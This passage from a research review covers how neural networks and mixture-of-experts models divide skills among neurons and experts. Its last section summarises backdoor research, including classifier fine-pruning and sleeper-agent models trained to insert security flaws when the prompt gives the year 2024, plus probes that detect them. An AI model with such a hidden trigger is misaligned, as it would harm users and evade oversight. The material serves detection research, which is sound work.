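Nobody has a list of the computations a language model has learned, so researchers have nothing to check the parts they find against. They can come closer to such a check by training a network on tasks they choose, since they then know which computations the tasks share. They can also force a network to use few connections and compare it with one trained normally.

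### Many tasks in one recurrent network

Much of this work uses recurrent networks. Yang and colleagues trained networks with 256 units, each on all 20 of a set of small tasks borrowed from neuroscience. One input specifies the task. Some tasks require a response in the direction of a stimulus, and "anti" tasks require one in the opposite direction. Others require the network to remember a direction, or to judge one of two stimuli and ignore the other.

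After training, the units formed clusters that each served a group of tasks. In two of the tasks, for example, the network received the same pair of stimuli but had to base its decision on a different one. Each task had its own group of units, and a third group served both. When the researchers silenced the first task's group, the network could no longer do that task but could still do the others. Silencing the shared group impaired performance on all the decision tasks. The design of the two tasks explains this division, because they differ in which stimulus the network must select but not in how it decides.

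Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied networks trained on 15 similar tasks. They looked for fixed points, which are activity states that stay the same while the input does. They gradually changed the input from one task's instruction to another's, and counted a fixed point as shared if it moved smoothly between the two. Tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of fixed points, with a position for each direction. A few computations, unlike any in the other tasks, had their own patterns.

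These networks show conditional use, specialisation and some grouping. However, each cluster performs one step of a task, and each task combines several clusters, much as five blocks of ten neurons could fire together in the 1,000-neuron example. The experiments don't test rarity, because all the tasks came up regularly in training.

Whether the clusters consist of separate units depends on the activation function. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different designs. More than 80% of those with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) formed more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or a non-negative version of it formed only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed. To compare two tasks $A$ and $B$, they measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each task, $V_A$ and $V_B$, and computed

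$$\frac{V_A-V_B}{V_A+V_B}$$

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) measured how specialised units were across two tasks with no computations in common. The measure is 1 for a unit that varies only in task $A$, −1 for one that varies only in task $B$, and near 0 for one that varies equally in both. In tanh networks, only 30% of units were specialised, and most contributed similarly to both tasks. But the two tasks separated when the analysis divided the space of activations into directions instead of units.

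A test on individual neurons can therefore miss separate computations even without superposition. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that if activity can't be negative and training penalises high activity, the easiest way to keep two computations from interfering is to give them different units. SwiGLU neurons can have negative outputs, so the pressure to use different units may be weaker in current language models.

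### A race between shared and separate pathways

Driscoll and colleagues found the same sharing in noise-free networks nearly ten times as large, which suggests that networks don't reuse parts simply because they have too few units. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) instead attributes the reuse to shared pathways learning faster.

Researchers have analysed gated linear networks, in which every layer is linear but gates switch parts of the network on or off for each input. These networks resemble ReLU networks, except that the researcher sets the gates in advance, which makes it possible to calculate how learning proceeds.

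Suppose a network has $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output, and must learn the same mapping for all $M^2$ routes between them. Each route passes through weights specific to its input, then hidden weights, then weights specific to its output. For one component of the mapping, let $b$ be the strength of the input weights and of the output weights, and $h$ the strength of the hidden weights. The remaining error is $E=S-b^2hD$, where $S$ describes how inputs and outputs are related in the data and $D$ how much the inputs vary. The argument then has four steps:

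1. Training changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the other weights on the same route, averaged over all examples. Weights that take part in more examples therefore learn faster.
2. Suppose each hidden pathway serves $P$ routes, formed by $\sqrt P$ inputs and $\sqrt P$ outputs. Its hidden weights take part in a fraction $P/M^2$ of the examples, and the weights that connect it to one input or output take part in $\sqrt P/M^2$.
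3. With $\tau$ setting the overall speed of learning, the strengths change at the rates
$$\tau\frac{db}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,hb\,E,\qquad \tau\frac{dh}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,b^2E$$
4. If a network contains both shared and separate pathways, their outputs add up and they learn from the same error. The shared ones grow faster and bring $E$ close to zero, so the separate ones stop learning while they are still weak.

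With ten inputs and ten outputs, the factors in front are:

| Routes per hidden pathway | Input and output weights | Hidden weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully separate) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 (fully shared) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The lead also grows over time, because each weight's rate depends on the strength of the other weights on the route. The fourth step needs an error computed from the summed output. Jacobs and colleagues avoided this blended rule in 1991 to get separate experts.

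This bias towards sharing applies only when one pathway can serve many routes. The same theory allows separate pathways for tasks that need different computations. One example is XOR, where the network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Saxe and colleagues found four types of hidden neuron in ReLU networks trained on XOR. The networks' learning curves closely matched those of a gated network with a separate pathway for each of the four possible input combinations.

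If the argument extends to language models, a rare skill should rely on common pathways wherever they can help. A pathway used in one example in a million receives only about a millionth of the training signal, so common pathways will have removed whatever error they can before the rare pathway develops. The skill would need its own weights only for what the common pathways can't do.

### Skills whose frequencies follow a power law

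As language models grow, their loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of parameters, yet some abilities appear suddenly. To explain both, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn discrete skills, or "quanta", with the most useful first, and that how often each skill is needed to predict text follows a power law.

Number the skills from most to least frequent, and suppose that each prediction needs exactly one. The probability that it needs skill $k$ is

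$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Let the loss on a prediction be $u$ before the model has learned the necessary skill and $v$ afterwards. A model with the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

$$L_n=v+(u-v)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\approx\;v+\frac{u-v}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

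If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the total parameter count $N$. The reducible part of the loss therefore falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, a smooth curve made up of many sudden improvements.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to compute whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Separate control bits indicated the subtask, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while average loss fell as the theory predicts.

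In the Pythia language models, loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083. With this value for $\alpha$, the theory predicts a great many rarely used skills. The 33,000th most common skill would be needed for about one prediction in a million. If the power law continues indefinitely, all rarer skills together would account for about 40% of predictions.

The quantization model of neural scaling doesn't predict that skills occupy separate weights. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as a "computational module", but their derivation of scaling laws uses only how often each skill is needed, how much it lowers the loss and how much capacity it takes up. The result would be the same if every skill were spread over all the neurons in superposition.

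Michaud and colleagues also searched for skills in a real model. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, computed how each token's loss would change with every weight, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups were coherent, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. But the grouping doesn't establish where the skills are in the network, because tokens with dissimilar gradients can use the same weights. For example, the gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a cosine similarity of zero, although both are nonzero for both weights.

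Group sizes fell with rank with an exponent of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this only weakly supports the prediction. They also found that on most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, which suggests that most predictions use several skills, if discrete skills exist at all. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training time.

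Networks can also behave as if their skills were independent without storing them in separate neurons. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) suggests that this happens in the artificial subtask problem because the parameters useful for frequent skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones. The network therefore learns them in stages that hardly interact, even though the skills may end up in the same neurons.

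### Whether a skill can be pruned out

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether a general model can be turned into a specialist by deleting the neurons that its other skills use. They extended the artificial problem so that subtasks could be combined. When several control bits are on, the network has to determine whether the number of ones across all the corresponding bits is odd or even.

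These combined skills depended heavily on simpler ones during training. When the training data included four simple subtasks as well as their combination, 27 of 40 networks learned the combination within two billion examples, but none of the 40 did when the data included only the combination. This is probably because one layer solves the simple subtasks and the next combines the answers. If so, the combined skill has no self-contained subnetwork, because it relies on weights that the simple skills also use.

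For the pruning test, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated combinations of three subtasks each. They removed the neurons that mattered least for the first combination until a little retraining could no longer restore the network's ability on it. At that point, some ability on the second combination could still be recovered in many networks, but in others it was gone. The networks differed in their random starting weights, so the same data and design can produce either entangled or fairly separate skills.

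Further training on the first combination with a penalty known as the group lasso made the separation much cleaner. If $\theta_i$ are the weights and $g$ is the group of weights belonging to one neuron, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Suppose two neurons have two weights each. If each neuron has the weights 3 and 0, the sum of their L2 norms is 6. If one neuron has both 3s and the other has only zeros, the sum is about 4.2. Training with this penalty therefore tends to empty whole neurons. After this training, the researchers could remove more neurons without losing the first combination, but they could no longer recover the second.

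Michaud and colleagues also tried to specialise Llama-3.2-1B in Python code. They removed the neurons with the lowest estimated effect on Python text, then retrained the model on Python text. After moderate retraining, a model with randomly chosen neurons removed did equally well. They conclude that the neurons don't seem to divide into Python and non-Python ones, at least not in a way their estimates can detect.

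This result is less decisive because retraining might have replaced specialists that random pruning destroyed. Predicting Python also takes many skills, some of which the model needs for ordinary text. The result is evidence against a large, irreplaceable block of Python neurons, but small groups of neurons for particular features of Python could still exist.

### Transformers with one weight in a thousand

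If ordinary training mixes skills together, training under different constraints might keep them apart. To test this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest, gradually lowering the number kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

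To measure how localised the models' skills were, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss. The mask could remove neurons, attention channels, and a layer's reads from or writes to individual dimensions of a token's representation. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activity. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights connecting its parts.

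At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from a sparse model severely damaged performance on that circuit's task. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the place where the string must close.

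Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how Gao and colleagues count connections. Their method removes parts of the model but not the individual connections between them. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten dimensions count as 100 connections, even if only ten are useful. A sparse model has already lost most of its connections by design, so the comparison may overstate how many more connections the dense model needs for a task.

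Still, the experiment shows that a small language model can reach the same loss with much more compact circuits, so good prediction doesn't require skills to be as spread out as they are in dense models. But ordinary training rewards only good prediction, and the sparse models with these compact circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also haven't yet managed to scale the sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

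Imposing sparsity made the skills much easier to locate, but it did not isolate these circuits from the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of its parts also respond to other things in ordinary code.

A dense model may not contain the same circuits in a tangled form, but some evidence suggests that it uses similar methods. The sparse model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would cause errors. Such lists caused errors in both the sparse model and similarly capable dense models. The researchers also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated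 the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. The dense model therefore represents this information in a usable direction, but that direction could involve many neurons.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared circuits more directly by training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The new circuits overlapped with the original ones by about 40–50%. The study concludes that the extra training reorganised the computation rather than just removing connections that did little. Sparsity training may therefore create some of the separation between circuits seen in sparse models.

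### Conditions that favour separation or sharing

Whether a network learns shared or separate pathways depends heavily on how many combinations of input and output appear in its training data. Saxe and colleagues simulated networks with ten kinds of input and ten of output, and varied how many outputs each input was paired with in training. Once each input was paired with about 40% of the outputs, the networks reliably learned shared pathways and could handle combinations that were absent from training. With fewer pairings they often could not, which suggests they had learned separate pathways. The threshold was similar for networks trained on handwritten digits with 100 possible rotations of the image and 100 rearrangements of the output.

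The scale of the starting weights also matters. In the same networks, small random weights led to shared representations, while large ones let the network fit the training data without changing its internal representations much, so each kind of input kept its own random representation. Both kinds of network performed equally well on combinations they had practised and differed only on unpractised ones.

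Networks trained on several tasks tend to use separate directions of activity for a task that requires an unusual computation. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes networks trained on five tasks that involve choosing between options. The networks used largely overlapping directions of activity for four of them. The fifth task presented the options one after another, so the network had to remember them, and the activity for this task was nearly perpendicular to the activity for the other four.

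Yang and colleagues trained networks on tasks one at a time while protecting the weights that earlier tasks needed. More units ended up serving both of the tasks they compared than when they trained networks on all the tasks together, so training one task at a time did not make the tasks more separate. Penalties on individual weights affected the number of clusters less than the activation function did. Penalising whole neurons can separate skills, as the group lasso did, and so can training methods that assign chosen data to particular experts.

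Ordinary text combines grammar, vocabulary and subject matter freely, which should favour shared parts of the network. Ordinary sentences about a rare topic would then use mostly common parts. Separate parts are more likely for text that common skills can't produce, such as a memorised string of arbitrary characters.

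## How networks built from experts divide their work

The experts in an MoE model are separate by design, so researchers can study what each one does without first finding it. They still disagree about whether experts specialise in subjects such as biology, in particular words and punctuation marks, or in nothing that people can easily describe.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) traces the disagreement to early open models. Mixtral's developers found in 2024 that its routing, which picks two of eight experts for each token, depended more on syntax and the token itself than on the subject. OLMoE's developers, whose model runs eight of 64 experts, reported experts that favoured particular subjects. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) suggests that Mixtral's experts specialise so little because they probably started as copies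 of a dense model's layers. For later models, much of the disagreement comes from how developers balance the experts during training and how researchers measure specialisation.

### The pressure towards equal use

Left alone, a router tends to favour a few experts. An expert that receives slightly more tokens early in training learns faster, so the router sends it still more, and the others stay undertrained. Developers usually counter this by adding a load-balancing loss:

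$$L_{\mathrm{bal}}=\alpha N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_iP_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the share of the router's choices that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ the average score the router gives it, and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. The loss is $\alpha$ if all experts receive equal shares and $\alpha N$ if one expert receives everything.

Because $f_i$ is a count, it has no gradient, and the loss acts only through the router's scores. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, derive its effect on one token $x$ in a batch of $T$ tokens. If $s_k(x)$ is the score of expert $k$, which the router computes from the product $r_k\cdot x$, then

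$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{bal}}}{\partial(r_k\cdot x)}=\frac{\alpha}{T}\,s_k(x)\Big(Nf_k-\sum_i s_i(x)\,Nf_i\Big)$$

$Nf_k$ is 1 for an expert with an equal share and 2 for one with twice that. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the score of an expert that is busier than the token's other options and raises the score of one that is less busy. The formula does not depend on whether that expert is useful for the token.

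An expert for a rare subject always receives fewer tokens than the others, so the load-balancing loss keeps pushing the router to use it on other text. The push is proportional to the expert's score, $s_k(x)$, so it is weak wherever that score is already near zero, and a very selective expert might stay selective. This is less likely with the method used in DeepSeek-V3, which adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts and raises the bias by a fixed step whenever the expert has received too few tokens. A rare specialist's bias would keep rising until the router also sent it tokens from outside its subject. In a layer that runs eight of 128 experts on each token, both methods push every expert towards running on 6.25% of tokens.

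How much the load-balancing loss suppresses specialisation depends on which tokens developers compute it over. Large training runs split each batch across many processors, and each processor often computes the loss on only its own few sequences, which may all be about the same subject. Suppose a layer has one expert for code and one for prose, and half of all the text is code. Over the whole batch, each expert receives half the tokens and the loss is $\alpha$, its ideal value. On a processor that has only code, the code expert receives every token and the loss is $2\alpha$, so training pushes the layer to send half the code to the prose expert.

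Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 43 billion parameters to test this in *Demons in the Detail*. When they balanced the use of experts within every few sequences, the experts ran about equally often on every subject, and none ran on more than 15% of the tokens from any subject they examined. When they balanced it across the whole batch, many experts ran on more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. The models also predicted text better, and perplexity in the smallest one fell from 8.17 to 8.04. Balancing across a random sample of the whole batch, no larger than one processor's share, also gave 8.04, so the improvement came from the variety of the text rather than its amount.

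According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances the load across experts over the whole batch. Some older findings of weak specialisation may therefore result from a training detail that has changed in newer models. But an expert that runs on a fifth of all mathematics tokens is not rarely used.

### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization* (January 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues reported that MoE models rely on a few experts whatever the subject. They gave three models questions from MMLU and grouped its 57 subjects into nine domains: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine, computing and engineering, social science, humanities, language, and business and law.

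In each layer, they ranked the experts by average routing weight within each domain. Candidates had to rank among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, meaning at least eight of the nine, where $k$ is the number of routed experts the model runs per token. They then computed the mean and variance of each candidate's ranks, and dropped any candidate if another had both a lower mean and a lower variance. For example, given candidates with means of 2, 3 and 4 and variances of 1, 0.5 and 2, the rule keeps the first two. They call the remaining experts a *standing committee*. The table shows the range over all MoE layers.

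| Model | Experts run per token | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64, plus 2 shared | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a committee despite its two shared experts. In OLMoE and Qwen3, common words such as "the" and "which" went to committee members in several domains, while technical terms went to many different experts. In the three layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite that Wang, Xu and colleagues single out, disabling one layer's committee cut accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They did not disable equally used experts outside the committee for comparison, so this test doesn't show that committee members matter more than other experts used as often.

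It also matters that they generally recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt, because multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject. An expert could dominate at that position and still receive only an equal share of tokens over a whole text. This is one way a committee could exist in a model with load balancing.

To check that MMLU's format wasn't responsible for the committees, they repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. They again found committees, each with one to four experts. But in six of the 14 layers they report, the new committee shared no experts with the MMLU committee. In those six layers, the committee stayed the same across exam subjects but changed with the kind of text.

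Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation based on the router, which computes its scores linearly and so has to send tokens with similar representations to similar experts. Suppose every token's representation is $\mu+\xi$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and $\xi$ varies. They prove that, in a simplified model, load balancing makes $r_k\cdot\mu$, the common part's contribution to expert $k$'s score, nearly equal for all experts, so it no longer affects which experts are chosen. But a component common only to exam questions could still send them all to the same experts, since training on ordinary text would do little to equalize that component's contribution across experts.

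### How the same expert can look general and specialised

In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found strong specialisation in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three models with a standing committee. Instead of counting how often the router chose an expert, they measured what each expert contributed. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three layers to break them into about a million features each. An MoE layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so the activation of an active feature $j$ splits exactly into one term per expert:

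$$a_j(x)=b_j+\sum_{e\,\in\,T_K(x)}s_e(x)\,\big(q_j\cdot\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)\big)$$

Here $q_j$ is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect the feature, $b_j$ is a constant, and the weights $s_e(x)$ of the chosen experts sum to one. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the positive contributions on average. Depending on the layer, 57–62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85–93% had one or two.

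Many of these experts covered narrow subjects. In layer 30, 87% of the features sampled from one expert concerned Java programming, compared with 2% of those sampled from the other experts. Another expert specialised in web pages (79% versus 4%) and a third in geometry (78% versus 2%). Some combined unrelated subjects, such as algorithms with exercise and health. More than a quarter of the experts mainly handled language, names or the form of the text, including punctuation.

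These percentages count features, not tokens. Suppose an expert runs on 900 common words that involve only ten different features and 100 Java tokens that involve 60 others. Java then accounts for 10% of the expert's tokens but 86% of its features, so the expert would look like a generalist by token count but a Java specialist by feature count.

Feature-based studies can also reach different conclusions. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) examined every expert in one layer of OLMoE and one layer of gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, it took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert and sorted them into about 50 topics. An expert's features covered an average of 10.8 topics in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with one topic for an expert with a single subject and about 16.6 for 20 random features. Most experts therefore served several unrelated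 subjects.

Lasy and colleagues use the term *superposed specialisation* for one expert specialising in several unrelated subjects. They suggest that such subjects can share an expert with little interference because they seldom occur together, as in superposition among neurons. They also name load balancing over small batches as a possible cause, since it spreads related text across experts.

Herbst and colleagues argue instead that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In the late layers of OLMoE, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But splitting clusters into smaller ones can raise this kind of score and never lower it, so the increase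 is weaker evidence of narrow tasks than it seems.

They also had a language model describe several hundred experts, and most of the descriptions worked well for telling an expert's texts from others. The model based each description on the texts where the expert's output was largest, so the descriptions may fit the expert's ordinary work less well. Neurons inside the experts were also more selective than those in dense layers, but inneratom-ai found that the router's sorting of tokens may explain much of this difference.

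### Groups of neurons that cross expert boundaries

Whole experts may simply be the wrong unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, a November study, compared individual neurons in six MoE models. They scored neuron $i$ of expert $e$ on a collection of texts $D$ by

$$I_i(D)=\|u_i\|\sqrt{\sum_{x\in D}\big(s_e(x)\,a_i(x)\big)^2}$$

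where $a_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $u_i$ its outgoing weights. The score is high if the neuron adds a lot to the layer's output, after the router's weighting. They applied it to chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and kept the top 6.25% of each layer's neurons for each kind of text.

Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% expected for random sets. Part of this pattern arises because the router sends similar texts to the same experts. But after allowing for how many neurons each expert supplied, samples of the same kind still shared 22–40 percentage points more than expected, so the same neurons also recur within the experts.

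Between 28% and 40% of the neurons selected for one kind of text were not selected for any other. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 83% of these exclusive neurons were in about 16% of the experts, roughly 20 of the 128 in each layer. These experts also contained neurons for other subjects, but the router used them more often for the subject whose neurons were over-represented there. This helps explain why some researchers find that routing depends on the subject while others find no clear boundaries between experts.

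The groups depend on the form of a task as well as its subject. The groups for multiple-choice questions and free-form answers in the same category shared only 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues deleted half of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, choosing them by their scores on calibration data. The pruned model scored 4% on a programming test when the data covered 11 kinds of text and task, and 66.8% when it covered only the five that involve generating text. Some neurons were therefore essential for programming but easy to delete by mistake if the calibration data gave them too little weight.

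### Training experts to separate by subject

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, May 2026) showed that a small change to routing makes experts form groups by subject. For each training document, the router averages each expert's score over all the tokens and picks the $d$ experts with the highest averages. It then chooses experts for each token only from this pool. The method needs no subject labels, because text within one document usually concerns one subject.

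The pool size, $d$, varies randomly from 8 to 127 between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of any size. EMO also needs load balancing over many documents at once, because balancing over only a few would push each document's tokens towards all the experts, which conflicts with restricting them to a pool.

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO, which has 14 billion parameters with 1 billion active per token, on a trillion tokens. They also trained an ordinary MoE with the same architecture on the same text. They then kept the most relevant experts for each subject area of MMLU and deleted the others.

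| Experts kept | Accuracy lost by EMO | Accuracy lost by the ordinary MoE |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

The complete ordinary MoE scores 42.4% on MMLU, so a loss of 15 points leaves it only 2.4 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Five examples were enough to choose a good set of experts for EMO. The complete EMO model scored 0.4 points higher than the ordinary MoE on MMLU and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of tests.

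Clustering tokens by the experts they used showed how routing differed between the models. Clusters in the ordinary model contained prepositions or definite articles, while those in EMO covered subjects such as health or American politics. EMO's experts had therefore formed groups that could work alone on a subject. But only the reverse test, deleting just that group, would show whether the other experts could also handle the subject.

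EMO's experts are not rarely used either. The pool size $d$ is spread evenly between 8 and 127, so the average pool contains 67.5 of the 127 routed experts, and the average expert is available to about half of all training documents.

### Confining a chosen capability

EMO lets the groups emerge from the data. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way for developers to decide where a network learns something. Normally, every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, a training step becomes

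$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $m(x)$ has a 1 for each weight that example $x$ may change and a 0 for every other. If biology texts may change only 100 particular neurons, what the network learns about biology should end up there, and deleting those neurons after training should remove it. The network can stay dense, because the mask limits only which weights learn from an example and not which weights process it.

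*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a later variant, selective gradient masking, on an artificial bilingual dataset and on biology in Wikipedia. The method gave a better trade-off between removing the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest than leaving the targeted text out of training. The removal also withstood fine-tuning intended to restore the knowledge, unlike methods that remove knowledge after training. However, selective gradient masking makes training less efficient.

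With gradient masking, training on texts about a subject can remove that subject better than leaving the texts out, probably because filters miss some documents. An ordinary network learns from the missed documents with all its weights. Under gradient masking, the designated weights already predict such text fairly well, so a missed document leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. This resembles the race between shared and separate pathways. In the bilingual test, very little information from missed documents leaked into the rest of the network.

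*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several capabilities. Its method, GRAM, adds a removable module for each capability, so one training run produces versions of a model with different capabilities. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM retained and removed capabilities about as well as data filtering or fine-tuning a separate copy for each capability. When only some of the relevant text had labels, GRAM removed capabilities far better than both. The separation improved as the models grew, whereas Schoots and colleagues found that larger networks trained in the ordinary way spread a task over more weights.

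All these versions of gradient routing require developers to choose a capability before training and label at least some examples of it, so they can't isolate a behaviour that nobody anticipated.

### What experts can show about dense networks

Weak specialisation among experts doesn't refute the idea that dense networks are mixtures, because the experts may not match the network's natural groups of neurons. In the block layer of 1,000 neurons, for example, each input uses one of 20 blocks of 50. If ten experts each get five neurons from every block, every input activates five neurons in each expert. All ten experts then look like generalists, even though the layer is a perfect mixture.

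Real experts learn within their boundaries, so the mismatch should be less extreme. But developers fix the number and size of the experts in advance and push the router to use them equally. If skill frequencies follow a power law, as Michaud and colleagues propose, experts that each run on about 6% of tokens can't match the skills one to one, and each expert would have to combine many rare skills. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found neuron groups across expert boundaries, which is consistent with this.

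Strong specialisation in an MoE doesn't confirm the claim about dense networks either. A router sends each expert only some of the tokens, so experts can specialise even if dense training would never produce separate specialist subnetworks.

The ordinary MoE that Wang, Bhagia and Min trained alongside EMO is more informative. It had the same experts and training text, and EMO's results show that it could have developed usable subject groups with little loss in performance. It didn't, so learning to predict text evidently provides little pressure to gather a subject's computation in one place. There is even less pressure in a dense network, which doesn't have to choose which neurons to run. This is evidence against large subject-specific blocks in dense networks. It is much weaker evidence against small groups of neurons with narrow functions, which could exist in both experts and dense layers.

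## Where backdoors and learned misbehaviour sit in a network

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Whoever plants one knows both the trigger and the response, so backdoors allow a fairly direct test of whether rare behaviour has its own part of the network.

### Backdoors in classifiers

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built on an earlier observation that inputs containing the backdoor trigger activate neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. They ran backdoored classifiers on clean inputs, recorded the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deleted neurons starting with the least active. They stopped when accuracy on clean inputs dropped by more than 4%.

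| Task | Trigger | Backdoor success before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces | A pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Recognising spoken digits | A pattern of noise | 77% | 13% |
| Recognising traffic signs | A sticky note on the sign | 98% | 35% |

In the face recogniser, at least, the last convolutional layer contained neurons that the backdoor depended on and ordinary faces hardly activated. This is close to a rare specialist, although the test covers only one layer. But a neuron's inactivity on clean inputs was a poor sign that it served a backdoor. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and the backdoors survived until 68–82% of the layer's neurons had been removed.

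Liu and colleagues showed that someone who controls the training can make a backdoor share neurons with ordinary behaviour. To remove such backdoors, they combined pruning with further training on clean data, a method they called fine-pruning.

This approach doesn't transfer easily to language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) points out that a backdoor in a classifier changes one label from a fixed list, whereas one in a language model alters the whole generated text. The gated neurons in current models are also almost never completely inactive.

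### Sleeper agents and the probes that detect them

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to misbehave when it gave 2024, for example by inserting security flaws into code. *Sleeper Agents* reports that standard safety training did not remove such backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. This persistence is weak evidence about where the backdoors are in the network, because if a model already behaves well on every training example, training has no error to correct, whether the backdoor has its own neurons or shares them with other behaviour.

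Anthropic later found that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is a direction $d$ in activation space. The probe's score for a new prompt with activation $h$ is $d\cdot h$.

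The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor has a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. They were built without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and they didn't work on the same model without the backdoor. Their scores didn't depend on the date alone, because questions unrelated to code, on which the model behaves well in either year, scored low in both.

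The probes succeeded because the difference between safe and unsafe prompts dominated the model's activations. In some middle layers, activations for coding questions varied more along this direction than any other. Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The probes show that the information is easy to read, but any number of neurons can contribute to a direction, so this doesn't show that a separate subnetwork computes it.

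### A trigger that uses ordinary language circuits

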